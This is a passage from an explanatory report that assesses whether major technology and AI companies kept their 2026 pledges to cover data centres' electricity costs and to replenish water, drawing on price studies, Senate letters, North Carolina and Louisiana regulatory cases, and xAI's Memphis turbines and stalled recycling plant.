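Local residents may also object to data centres building their own power plants, which Ramanan (2026) warns could worsen air quality nearby if emissions are not limited. Utility Dive reports that PJM's market monitor has proposed a separate auction for data centres that cannot bring their own generation, in which PJM would buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then no longer pay the same capacity price as these data centres.

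### How much have data centres added to bills?

In PJM, the effect is now large enough for households to notice. The market monitor estimates that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if suppliers passed this cost on evenly. The estimate covers only capacity, not any effect on energy prices or transmission. The total wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour from the same period of 2025, so by this measure data centres would account for less than a third of the rise even if the whole $10.48 were new.

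National studies find smaller effects on households. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, who studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities serving them. They estimated what prices would have been without the data centres that opened between 2020 and 2025. *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of utility data from a longer period. By contrast, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centres had lowered household rates. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund.

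| Research | Period | Price | Estimated effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's market monitor, in Utility Dive | January–July 2026 | Wholesale, PJM only | $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the price |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, in Nordqvist | 2020–2025 | Household | $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or 4% of the increase |
| MIT, in EconoTimes | 2010–2024 | Household | 2.1% higher |
| Watten and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Household | 6% lower |
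| Kay and colleagues | 2021–2025 | Wholesale, national | 2–6% higher |

A new customer can lower everyone's rates because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so its fixed cost is $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 million megawatt-hours and adds $100 million to fixed costs, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to about $92. It would rise above $100 if the data centre added more than $200 million.

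This effect is hard to measure because data centres may choose places where power is cheap or easy to get. Watten and colleagues tried to correct for this using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres need fibre, so states with more planned highway later attracted more data centres. The method works only if the highway plan had no other effect on electricity prices, after allowing for each state's population and economic output. That is debatable because highways also attract factories and warehouses, which use electricity too. The researchers warn that shortages of equipment and generation could reverse their result.

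Simpler comparisons point the same way for those years. According to the American Public Power Association, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that a recent study by the laboratory found a similar pattern everywhere except PJM. But growing demand does not automatically lower rates. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, says that some utilities calculate rates from new costs but old, lower sales, which keeps rates higher than they should be.

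### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different years. The MIT and EPRI estimates stop in 2024, before PJM's first big capacity price increase reached households in June 2025. Retail electricity prices across the country rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, and *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) suggests that 2025 may have been a turning point. The older studies are good evidence that data centres need not raise bills, but weaker evidence about the much larger ones now under construction.

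The studies also make different assumptions about supply. Kay and colleagues remove data centres from their model but leave the same power plants in place, so they measure the immediate effect of extra demand. EPRI's method can also capture the effect of the plants and lines that utilities built in response to that demand. Both results could be right, because prices may rise at first and then fall if new supply arrives.

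Percentages can also mislead when they measure different things. The Harvard and Pennsylvania figure of 4% is a share of the increase in prices, while MIT's 2.1% is a share of the price itself, so the 4% is not the larger effect. Averages can hide local effects. Kay and colleagues found that data centres added less than $1 per megawatt-hour across most of Texas, while the Cornell study found wholesale prices nearly 17% higher around Dallas and Fort Worth.

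The conflict over which kinds of utility are most affected is harder to explain. MIT found the largest effect at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives, but a University of Southern California study summarised by Bot Mutiny found a small effect, mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. So it is too early to say which kind of utility protects its customers best.

Who owns the data centre may also matter. According to Nordqvist, the Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found no discernible price increase from the big technology companies' data centres, but found one from colocation centres, which rent space to other businesses. The study does not show that ownership caused the difference, and one of the researchers worked with Amazon as an academic adviser until April 2026. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for the local pledges, because Microsoft's excludes buildings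 it rents and Anthropic's includes no firm promise about capacity it leases in existing buildings.

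## Have the companies paid the electricity costs they promised to cover?

By early December 2026, there was no public proof that any company had broken its electricity pledge or kept it in full. Many of the data centres are not running yet, and the companies mostly keep the price they pay for power at the others confidential. The most useful evidence so far is how companies have responded when legislators and regulators tried to make the promises binding.

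### What seven companies told the Senate

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal started asking about electricity costs in December 2025, a month before Microsoft's pledge. They wrote to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and to CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix, which rent out computing or data centre space (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). They did not write to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. TechRadar's *Tech companies have paid lip service* quotes the senators' accusation that the companies spoke in favour of covering their energy costs but "their actions have shown the opposite".

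The senators sent written questions and published the replies, so they could learn only what the companies chose to disclose. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reported in *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026) that the companies did not answer questions about their contracts with utilities, including the rates they pay. In March 2026, senators asked the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, about its plans to survey large electricity users. They wanted annual figures from every data centre, partly to check whether companies were keeping their promises on cost, and said that without these figures policymakers were "operating in the dark" (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026).

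The replies that the senators released in January did show some change in the industry's position. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix said they would support separate rate classes for data centres. A rate class is a group of customers whose costs the regulator adds up separately, which makes it easier to see whether the group pays for what it uses. As recently as December 2024, Google had called a class just for data centres "discriminatory".

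Google promised the senators that it would pay for all the electricity it used and would be "contributing to other costs associated with growth". Contributing to those other costs is much less than covering them. Google made a considerably stronger public promise within a few months, when it signed the White House pledge in March.

The senators published their report, *Power and Profits*, in October 2026. They accuse the big technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centres, according to *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026). The report's main finding on costs is that none of the seven companies accepted the but-for standard, under which a data centre pays for every upgrade the utility would not have built without that data centre. Some also called high minimum bills unreasonable.

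All three authors are Democrats, and they published the report less than a month before the midterm elections. Van Hollen had introduced a bill to make data centres cover these costs. This is a reason for caution about the report's tone and emphasis, but it matters less for the finding on the but-for standard, because a company that accepted the standard could easily have said so.

The companies have a reasonable case against it. Google argued in its letter to the senators that data centres' steady demand can "help drive down the unit cost of electricity for all ratepayers", because it spreads a grid's fixed costs over more sales. Research on household rates before 2025 gives that argument some support. Shared upgrades can also benefit everyone. If a data centre pays the whole $200 million cost of a new line and a factory starts using the same line three years later, the factory connects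 cheaply at the data centre's expense. A regulator can make later users refund part of the cost. The shared benefit is a weaker reason to charge households, who may never have needed the line.

In July, Maryland lawmakers asked federal regulators to block $1.6 billion in projected transmission costs driven by AI infrastructure, which the lawmakers said would fall on the state's ratepayers (Brown, 2026, *Maryland Lawmakers Urge Federal Regulators to Stop Shifting Data Center Costs*).

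Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all signed the White House pledge, and declining to accept the but-for standard does not by itself break it. But the pledge covers "all" the delivery infrastructure a data centre requires, which seems to include a line that nobody would have built without the data centre. A company that signed the pledge and then refused to pay for such a line would need to justify the refusal. Objecting to high minimum bills is easier to defend, since a company can agree to pay for power it does not use and still think a particular minimum is too high.

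### North Carolina writes its own terms

Duke Energy, the main utility in North Carolina, expects data centres and other large users to account for more than 80% of its new demand, according to state officials cited in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). In 2026 the utility, the technology companies and the state's regulators negotiated how much of the cost those users should pay.

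In July, Duke Energy Carolinas, one of the group's two utilities in the state, reached a settlement in a case about its general rates. The signatories included Microsoft, which is developing two data centres in the state, and Andale, a subsidiary of Meta, according to Port City Daily (2026). The settlement removed three connection projects for unnamed large customers, worth $173.2 million, from the costs that Duke could recover through its new rates. WSOC-TV reports that Duke can ask for the money in a later case, although Public Staff, the state agency that represents customers, reserved the right to oppose the request. The settlement may therefore only postpone the charge. It also set a timetable for writing a large-load tariff.

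Duke Energy joined the White House pledge on 23 July, the day the administration widened it. North Carolina's governor and attorney general wanted the company to turn the promise into enforceable protections, according to *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally* (McLaughlin, 2026). The North Carolina Department of Justice highlighted the line in which companies promise to negotiate "new, separate rate structures" with utilities and states wherever they build.

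Two months later, the state utilities commission refused Duke's request to build a gas-fired plant, citing a "staggering" cost and uncertain need. In its order, the commission referred to Duke's commitment under the pledge and said the company had not established to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centres (DiGangi, 2026, *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*). The pledge did not oblige the commission to do this, but once Duke had promised that households would not pay for data centres, the commission could reasonably ask whether a new plant was for households or data centres.

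### What the October settlement announced and what it required

The commission had also published a model large-load tariff, which would have put large customers in a separate class, and asked for comments. On 6 October, before the commission had decided, Duke and several technology companies filed a settlement with different terms.

WSOC-TV's *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates to pay* (2026) described the settlement as a set of rules "to ensure data centers pay their fair share". The settlement would apply to projects of 50 MW or more. Existing rules did not protect other customers if a developer requested a large amount of power and never used it. Turner (2026), in *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff 'massive step'*, reported that the attorney general, who had been pressing Duke for months, called the proposed tariff a "massive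 step forward".

Advocacy groups that read the text were much less impressed. In *Duke Energy's Latest Lie*, a news release from the environmental group NC WARN, Heilman (2026) objects that the settlement covered grid equipment but not new power plants, which are likely to be the largest expense. Heilman also objects that developers would provide letters of credit rather than "pay" upfront, as Duke had put it. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay Duke if the developer breaks its contract.

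Suppose a data centre needs $100 million of transmission upgrades. If the developer pays in advance, Duke has no upgrade costs to recover from other customers. If the developer provides a letter of credit instead, Duke finances the upgrades and recovers the $100 million, plus a return, through its rates. The letter protects other customers if the data centre closes early, but it does not determine how much of the cost they pay if the data centre stays open.

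NC WARN, which is campaigning for a two-year freeze on data centres, is right that a guarantee is different from a payment. But it goes too far in saying that other customers would bear the costs unless a developer broke its contract. The data centre would also pay towards the upgrades through its monthly charges, and the settlement included a minimum charge meant to ensure this.

Groups that wanted a stronger tariff rather than a freeze found other weaknesses. *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*, a release by Winckler for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, quotes the group's Eddy Moore on an "escape hatch" that would let data centres pay only 25% of their remaining electricity costs. A company with $200 million of charges left on its contract could leave for $50 million. If it no longer needed the power, leaving would save it $150 million, so the fee would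 not stop it from leaving.

The groups also objected that the settlement created no separate customer class for data centres. Without one, nobody has to track what they cost Duke and what they pay it. That would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the companies were keeping their pledge, even if the rates were fair.

Commissioner Donald van der Vaart objected to the process. Duke had negotiated the tariff inside its rate case, which left out many interested parties. Van der Vaart said the case was not an "adequate vehicle" for resolving the issue.

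The commission issued its orders on 16 November. It kept some of the settlement's requirements and added others, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). A data centre above 100 MW must now sign a contract for at least 15 years. The minimum bill is based on 75% of contracted demand, so a data centre that reserves 200 MW but uses only 100 MW pays demand charges on 150 MW.

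| Issue | What critics found in the October settlement | What the commission ordered in November |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for one data centre | Upfront payments too low | The data centre must contribute to the cost |
| Transmission upgrades | Letters of credit, not payments | Letters of credit; the division of some costs is undecided |
| New power plants | Not covered | Security against the cost of plants left without a customer; the formula is undecided |
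| Leaving early | As little as 25% of remaining costs | A possible payment for power plants when the contract ends |

The undecided items are the most expensive ones. The tariff now includes a charge for power plants left behind when a data centre departs, which partly meets NC WARN's first objection. But the commission has not yet set the formula, so the charge could be large or trivial. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented four of the groups in the case, supported parts of the tariff but opposed the orders as a whole.

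Federal regulators have left similar questions open. In October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees transmission between states, approved separate rules from Duke Energy Carolinas for connecting large users. Commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" and said that consumer protections were inadequate across the country (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

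The November orders also raised everyone's rates. Duke estimates that the monthly bill for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours will rise by $6.53 in 2027 and another $4.66 in 2028 for customers of Duke Energy Carolinas, and by $9.62 and then $5.89 for customers of Duke Energy Progress, the group's other utility in the state. *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan* (Turner, 2026) notes that some of the most vulnerable customers will be hit harder than others. A general rate case covers all of a utility's costs, so these increases do not show that the technology companies broke their word. But North Carolina households heard in July that they would not pay for data centres and in November that their bills were going up, which shows why residents find the promises hard to believe.

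### How companies behave in tariff cases

Tariff cases are where the companies' promises about rates first fall due, and their arguments there are partly on the public record.

The record in North Carolina is mixed. Nick Jimenez, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center quoted by Winckler, said that Duke and the hyperscalers had gone "from opposing any large load tariff" to proposing one with many of the right protections, but in forms that were "far too lenient". Jimenez is an opponent, but his description fits the order of events, since the companies reached their settlement after the commission had published a stricter model. They may have wanted to cover their own costs, or they may have expected a tariff and preferred to write it themselves.

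A company can intend to cover its costs and still object to a tariff because it disputes how the utility calculated them, especially when the utility earns a return on whatever it builds. A better test of good faith is whether the company proposes another way to cover the same cost or tries to leave part of it with other customers. A 25% exit payment looks more like an attempt to leave them part of the cost.

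Jacobs, the Union of Concerned Scientists analyst, points out that no single politician or agency has the authority to keep all data centre costs out of household bills. He argues that utilities and data centre companies could keep much of the cost out of those bills themselves through the contracts they sign. A company is free to offer a utility better terms than the tariff requires, and doing so would be strong evidence that its pledge was sincere.

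Congress may require the companies to pay some of these costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating a broad energy bill with a provision that would require AI companies and developers to pay for the power and grid improvements their data centres need, as Greenwood reports. A much weaker bill, which passed the House in September, would only have state utilities "consider" holding large users responsible for the costs they cause, according to NPR's *AI data centers* (2026).

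### Meta and Entergy in Louisiana

Meta is building a very large data centre called Hyperion in Richland Parish, north-east Louisiana. In August 2025 the state's Public Service Commission allowed the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, to build three gas-fired plants to serve it. The plants will have a combined capacity of about 2,260 MW and are expected to cost around $3.2 billion.

Meta agreed to pay towards the plants under a 15-year contract. Gas plants usually last 30 years or more, and the dispute over bills is mostly about the years after the contract ends. If Entergy spread the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would still be unpaid when the contract expired. Meta might renew, or Entergy might need the plants for other customers by then. If neither happened, households and businesses would pay the balance. Entergy expects other customers to benefit overall because Meta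 will help to cover the fixed costs of the whole system. Consumer groups think Entergy has underestimated the risk.

The project also needs a high-voltage line costing about $550 million, and Entergy planned to recover that cost from its customers generally. Entergy regards the line as a benefit to the whole region. Under the but-for standard, Meta would pay for all of it unless Entergy would have built it without Meta.

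Meta signed the White House pledge seven months after the commission approved these terms. If the pledge applies to Hyperion, Meta has promised to pay the full cost of the new supply and all the delivery infrastructure the site requires, which is more than the 2025 terms seem to guarantee. But the pledge mainly covers new demand, and its text is unclear on whether it reopens deals regulators had already approved. Meta could remove the doubt by extending its contract to match the life of the plants, or by paying for the line.

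### xAI's gas turbines

A company can keep an electricity pledge and still harm its neighbours. Generating power on site reduces the strain on the grid, and the White House pledge allows companies to "build" their own supply. But none of the pledge's five items concerns air pollution.

xAI (now SpaceXAI) took this approach in Memphis. It opened its first data centre there, Colossus 1, in 2024, before the local grid could deliver enough power, and brought in gas turbines mounted on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 of them from aerial images in the spring of 2025. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had heavy industry close by.

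The legal dispute is over whether the company needed permits before running the turbines. The federal Clean Air Act generally requires a permit before construction starts on a large fixed source of pollution. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which they said could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines at the site.

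The company then installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply its second data centre, Colossus 2. It again ran some turbines as temporary equipment while it applied for a permanent permit. The state's permit board approved a permanent permit for 41 turbines in March 2026. The civil-rights organisation NAACP and environmental groups have contested the turbines at both sites, arguing that the company should have obtained permits first.

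Permits can require emission controls and monitoring that residents can enforce, though they don't eliminate the pollution. The pledge gives residents no right to enforce it.

The turbines also show that a promise may not bind the company that benefits. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of both data centres. Anthropic can run its models on capacity it leases at Colossus 1, but it has made the neighbours no definite promise about its effect on their electricity prices, and no promise at all about their air. The same issue may arise where Anthropic plans to generate power from gas on site, although it has at least said it will pay for the fuel there.

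### Verdicts by company

| Company | Promise | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rates that cover the full cost of serving its sites | Supports separate rate classes; has not disclosed what it pays | Untestable at many existing sites; too early at new ones |
| Microsoft and Meta | Negotiate separate rates wherever they build | Both joined the July settlement in North Carolina | Partly kept |
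| Meta | Pay the full cost of new supply and delivery | A 15-year contract in Louisiana for plants that should last longer | Too early to judge |
| Google and Amazon | Pay the full cost of new supply and delivery | Have not disclosed what they pay | Too early to judge |
| OpenAI | Pay its own way at every Stargate site | Plans that depend mostly on partners | Too early to judge |
| xAI | Build, bring or buy the new power it needs | Turbines in Memphis and Southaven | Partly kept |
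| Anthropic | Pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed for connection | No public record of payments | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic | Estimate and cover its effect on prices | No estimate or payment has come to light | Too early, unless New Carlisle counts |
| Anthropic | Explore ways to address the effects of leased capacity | None possible | Untestable |

The first verdict on Microsoft is harsher than it may look, because the company has had to keep this promise all year. The promise covers data centres that were already running in January 2026, which are billed every month. Outsiders can check the rate where Microsoft pays a published tariff, but where it has a confidential contract, only Microsoft, the utility and perhaps the regulator know whether the rate covers the cost. Microsoft could fix this by publishing its rates or letting an auditor compare them with the cost of service.

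The two "partly kept" verdicts are narrow. Microsoft and Meta have taken part in negotiations in one state, and the resulting tariff is unfinished. xAI has clearly provided some of its own power, but it began doing so before the pledge existed, and it is not publicly known whether the company pays the full cost of the power it takes from the grid.

Amazon has at least tried to support its case with evidence. On the day the senators' first letters became public, it released a study it had commissioned from the energy consultancy E3, TechRadar reports. The study may be correct, but it can't settle the question, because Amazon chose the analysts and controls much of the data.

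Anthropic's obligations depend heavily on how its pledge classifies New Carlisle, its Amazon-owned site in Indiana. If the site counts as one that Anthropic developed with a partner for its own work, the company has been obliged since February, or since whenever the pledge began to apply, to estimate the site's effect on electricity prices. If it counts instead as leased capacity, Anthropic has made no firm commitment there. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a list of the sites its pledge covers.

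An estimate would be difficult but possible. New Carlisle is on PJM's grid, where the market monitor attributes $29.4 billion in capacity costs to data centres. A company responsible for 1% of data centre demand on that grid would owe about $294 million if it paid a proportional share. The company's true effect could be larger or smaller, since prices do not rise in a straight line with demand. But the figure gives a rough idea of what "estimate and cover" could cost Anthropic if it applied the promise broadly.

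## Have they kept their promises on water?

Utilities meter the water that data centres take, so a promise about water should be easier to check than one about electricity prices. But the answer depends heavily on which water a company counts and where it returns water. Microsoft has published the regional figures it promised in January 2026. They show that in the year to June 2025 it returned more water than it took at only two of the 11 American locations it listed. xAI has missed the deadline for a recycling plant it promised Memphis. The big company-wide targets are not due until 2030.

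### Where the water goes

A data centre's water withdrawal is all the water it takes from a river, an aquifer or the city's pipes. Its consumption is the part it does not return, usually because the water has evaporated. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, found that a typical large data centre consumes 74% of what it withdraws.

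Most of that water is used for cooling. Traditional cooling towers remove the chips' heat by evaporating water all year round. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the chips, and chillers pass the heat to the outside air. Two Microsoft executives, Priest and Solomon, write in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that one of the company's data centres uses about 200 to 300 million gallons a year with cooling towers and none with closed loops. They describe about 90% of Microsoft's own data centres as "low- to zero-water", but that group includes sites that cool with outside air and evaporate water only on hot days, which can still use up to 79 million gallons a year.

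Dry cooling uses more electricity. Google says that cooling with water instead of air cuts a data centre's energy use by roughly 10%, according to Quartz (2026). Fuel-burning and nuclear power plants also need cooling water, so generating the extra electricity offsets some of the water saved. As an invented example, suppose an evaporative data centre uses 900 million kilowatt-hours a year and evaporates 150 million gallons on site, while a dry one uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours and evaporates nothing. If the local power plants consume half a gallon per kilowatt-hour, the dry design adds 50 million gallons at the plants but still saves 100 million overall. With wind or solar power, it would save nearly all 150 million.

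The dry design also needs much of its extra power on hot afternoons, when grids are often closest to their limits. A company can therefore use less of a town's water but put more strain on its grid, and keeping a promise about one can make a promise about the other more expensive to keep.

Companies usually leave the water consumed by the power plants that supply their data centres out of their figures. Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies that put this indirect consumption at 2.4 to 12 times what data centres consume on site.

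### What "water positive" means

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon have all promised to become "water positive" by 2030. The phrase refers to replenishing water through projects that a company counts as returning water to nature or to a supply system. None of the four targets includes the water used to generate electricity.

| Company | Target set | What it promises by 2030 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
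| Microsoft | 2020 | Replenish more than it withdraws | 108% of withdrawals in the year to June 2025 |
| Google | 2021 | Replenish 120% of the freshwater it consumes | 78% in 2025 |
| Meta | 2021 | Restore more than it consumes | Data centres consumed 776 million gallons in 2023 |
| Amazon | 2022 | Return more than its cloud business uses directly | 53% at the end of 2024 |

Microsoft's target is the strictest of the four because it is measured against withdrawals, which are always at least as large as consumption. The company originally published a target based on consumption, then made it harder by switching to withdrawals in its 2025 financial year. Under the old rule it could have claimed about 175%.

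Microsoft's total water use has still grown quickly. Its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) shows withdrawals rising from 1.8 billion gallons in the 2020 financial year to 3.5 billion in 2025, while consumption roughly doubled to 2.2 billion. Replenishment grew much faster, from about 80 million gallons to 3.8 billion, and more than doubled in the last year, according to Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026).

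Deloitte, an accounting firm, gave Microsoft's water withdrawal and consumption totals a limited review, which is less thorough than an audit. Some of the numbers behind those totals are estimates, because most Microsoft sites don't meter the water they discharge. Microsoft also revised its totals for earlier years after finding water use it had not reported.

Google is further from its goal. Its data centres used about 4.3 billion gallons of water in 2021, according to TechRadar's *Google's data center water usage is revealed*, and 7.7 billion in 2024, according to Latitude Media. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's water use hit another record in 2025. Google replenished about 7.7 billion gallons that year, or 78% of its freshwater consumption, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). That implies it consumed about 9.9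 billion gallons of freshwater.

Google replenished 18% of the water it consumed in 2023 and 64% in 2024. The share has risen since, but Google's pledge is 120%, as Trellis points out. The Free Press Journal reports that Google expects its current projects to return more than 19 billion gallons once they are all running. If they deliver that much every year, Google will meet its target as long as its consumption grows by less than about 60% from the 2025 level. It is too early to judge whether Google, Meta and Amazon have kept their promises on water.

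### How a dry basin can lose water under a 120% target

A company can replenish more water than it consumes in total and still leave one river basin with less, because water returned to one basin doesn't replenish another. Suppose a company consumes 60 million gallons a year in a desert basin and 40 million in a rainy one. It pays for projects that return 10 million gallons a year to the desert basin and 110 million to the rainy one, where land is cheap and wetlands are easy to restore. The company has replenished 120% of the water it consumed, but the desert basin is still losing 50 million gallons a year.

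Google's target allows this. Google (2026) restates the target it set in 2021 as replenishing more water than it consumes "on average" across its offices and data centres.

The volumes also depend on judgement. When a company pays to fix a leaking city pipe, it counts the water that would have escaped. If the city would have fixed the pipe the next year anyway, the company's money prevented only a year of leaks. Some of the leaking water may also have been seeping back into the aquifer. A restored wetland may release its water in spring even though the town needs it in August. Outside firms calculated the volumes for Microsoft's projects, which helps, but they also have to estimate what would have happened without the projects.

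### Microsoft's local promise, site by site

At least as written, Microsoft's January promise avoids the problem with averages because the company has to return the water to the districts it came from.

In July Microsoft published the regional water figures it had also promised, in a table of the data centres it owns and controls, so it has kept its promise to start publishing. Until then, Google had been the only large technology company to publish water use site by site, according to Latitude Media. However, Deloitte did not review Microsoft's site figures. The table also leaves out leased data centres and offices, and the sites it covers account for only about 36% of the company's worldwide water withdrawals.

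| US location, year to June 2025 | Withdrawn (million gallons) | Replenished (million gallons) | Share replenished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 259 | 707 | 273% |
| San Antonio, Texas | 111 | 244 | 220% |
| Quincy, Washington | 341 | 220 | 64% |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 70 | 32 | 46% |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Six others, in Virginia, Georgia, Illinois and Washington | 234 | 0 | 0% |
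| All 11 | 1,065 | 1,219 | 114% |

Across the 11 locations, Microsoft returned 14% more water than it took, but it returned less than it took at nine of them. The surplus in Phoenix covers the deficits elsewhere. Water saved in Arizona doesn't help wells in Boydton, Virginia, though Phoenix is a sensible place to start because it is much drier.

Microsoft's record in Quincy looks better when drinking water is counted separately. About 74% of the water it used there was recycled or otherwise unfit to drink, so the company returned more than twice the drinking water it took.

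These figures cover a year that ended six months before Microsoft made the promise, so they are a baseline and don't show a breach. Microsoft expects replenishment projects to start delivering by the middle of 2030 at the six locations that have none, but it does not say they will replenish more water than it withdraws. Its sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, said the larger aim was still to replenish water in the watersheds it comes from, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026).

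Microsoft has loosened the wording of its water promise. In January it told communities it would "replenish more of your water than we use". In its July sustainability report, it summarised the same plan as a promise to "replenish water in priority regions", which drops both the comparison with use and the commitment to every community. Microsoft adds in the accompanying fact sheet that not every place where it operates needs replenishment or would benefit from it.

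That may well make sense hydrologically, and a town beside Lake Michigan may have better uses for the money. But Microsoft did not announce that it was narrowing the promise, and if it starts leaving communities out for this reason, the correct verdict will be "quietly changed". For now, "too early to judge" is fairer, because the report still refers readers to the January plan and every American location in the table has a project that is delivering water or is expected to.

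Microsoft reports cutting its water-use intensity by 25% since 2022, towards a promised 40%. Its documents define intensity in two ways. The sustainability report uses litres per kilowatt-hour of energy, while Priest and Solomon use withdrawals per megawatt of capacity. The difference matters because a data centre that runs its chips harder uses more energy without adding capacity. Microsoft seems to be on course to meet its target by either measure, but its total withdrawals rose by about half over the same period.

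OpenAI and Anthropic gave no figures in their water promises, so those remain untestable.

### The Dalles and other figures that companies or cities withheld

Google opened its first data centre in The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon, in 2006. For years residents could not find out how much of the city's water Google used. When *The Oregonian* newspaper asked for the records, the city fought for 13 months to keep them secret. The city settled in late 2022, and it and Google agreed to disclose annual figures.

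The records showed that Google used 274.5 million gallons of water in 2021. By 2025 it was using about 550 million, nearly 40% of the water The Dalles consumed, according to Latitude Media. OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) reports that Google's share was 12% in 2012.

Google argued at the time that it had used about as much water in 2021 as three large cherry farms might. It also gave the city water rights, which it said would supply over 100 million gallons a year more than its planned expansion needed. Both points count in Google's favour, although its water use has since doubled to the equivalent of six farms. The city now wants federal forest land to enlarge its reservoir. Google says it is not behind the request, and the mayor, Richard Mays, said Google was "really not a factor in this at all".

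Google started publishing water use for individual sites in late 2022, after the lawsuit, but it has been less open about sites it is still planning. In Virginia, a local news outlet, the *Roanoke Rambler*, had to sue the water authority to learn how much water it had agreed to supply to a planned Google campus in Botetourt County. The amount was up to 2 million gallons a day by January 2028, and possibly 8 million later.

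Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, told Latitude Media that such figures show the most a site could draw on its worst day, not what it will use over a year. He is right that multiplying them by 365 wouldn't give a site's annual use. But residents need to know peak demand as well as annual use, because a utility has to build pipes and pumps for the worst day, which for a data centre usually comes in a heatwave, when everybody else wants water too.

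Leaked documents raise similar questions about Amazon and Microsoft. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and the investigative group SourceMaterial published an internal Amazon memo from 2022. The memo discussed publicising only the water that data centres use directly and leaving out the water used to generate their electricity, partly to protect the company's reputation. Amazon replied that the memo was obsolete and misrepresented its current approach. Leaving out indirect use is common in the industry, but the memo suggests that Amazon knew how much larger the full number was.

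Two weeks after Microsoft's January pledge, the *New York Times* reported an internal forecast that the company's data centres would use 28 billion litres (7.4 billion gallons) of water a year by 2030. Microsoft said it had since lowered the forecast to 18 billion litres (4.8 billion gallons) because of new water-saving methods. Even the lower figure is well above the 3.5 billion gallons that the whole company withdrew in its 2025 financial year. The forecast doesn't contradict the pledge, which never promised that total use would fall, but it would have been useful to towns weighing up the pledge.

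### xAI's recycling plant in Memphis

When xAI came to Memphis in 2024, it promised to build a plant to clean municipal wastewater for cooling the first Colossus data centre. The city draws all its drinking water from an aquifer, and local officials had suggested the plant as a way for xAI to win goodwill. xAI would buy drinking water from the utility until the plant was ready in autumn 2026, according to *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026).

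xAI broke ground on the plant in October 2025. By then it expected to finish by the end of 2026, according to The Daily Memphian's *‘This is what progress looks like,’ xAI breaks ground*. In March 2026 Gwynne Shotwell of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, praised the plant at the White House event where technology companies signed the electricity pledge, but work on the plant stopped in April.

Elon Musk said that xAI needed to finish its second data centre first and would then build the plant. The company said its plans "have not changed". The head of the Memphis utility pointed to the cost. xAI had hoped to keep it to $80 million, although the utility had told it at the outset to expect about $200 million. xAI had already put tens of millions of dollars into the site, so it probably did mean to build the plant when it made the promise. But when the plant and a data centre both needed money and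 attention, xAI put the data centre first.

Memphis could do little about it. Its land deal with xAI let the city buy the site back if the company made no substantial progress, but the city lost that right once xAI broke ground. The mayor's office acknowledged that it "cannot mandate construction".

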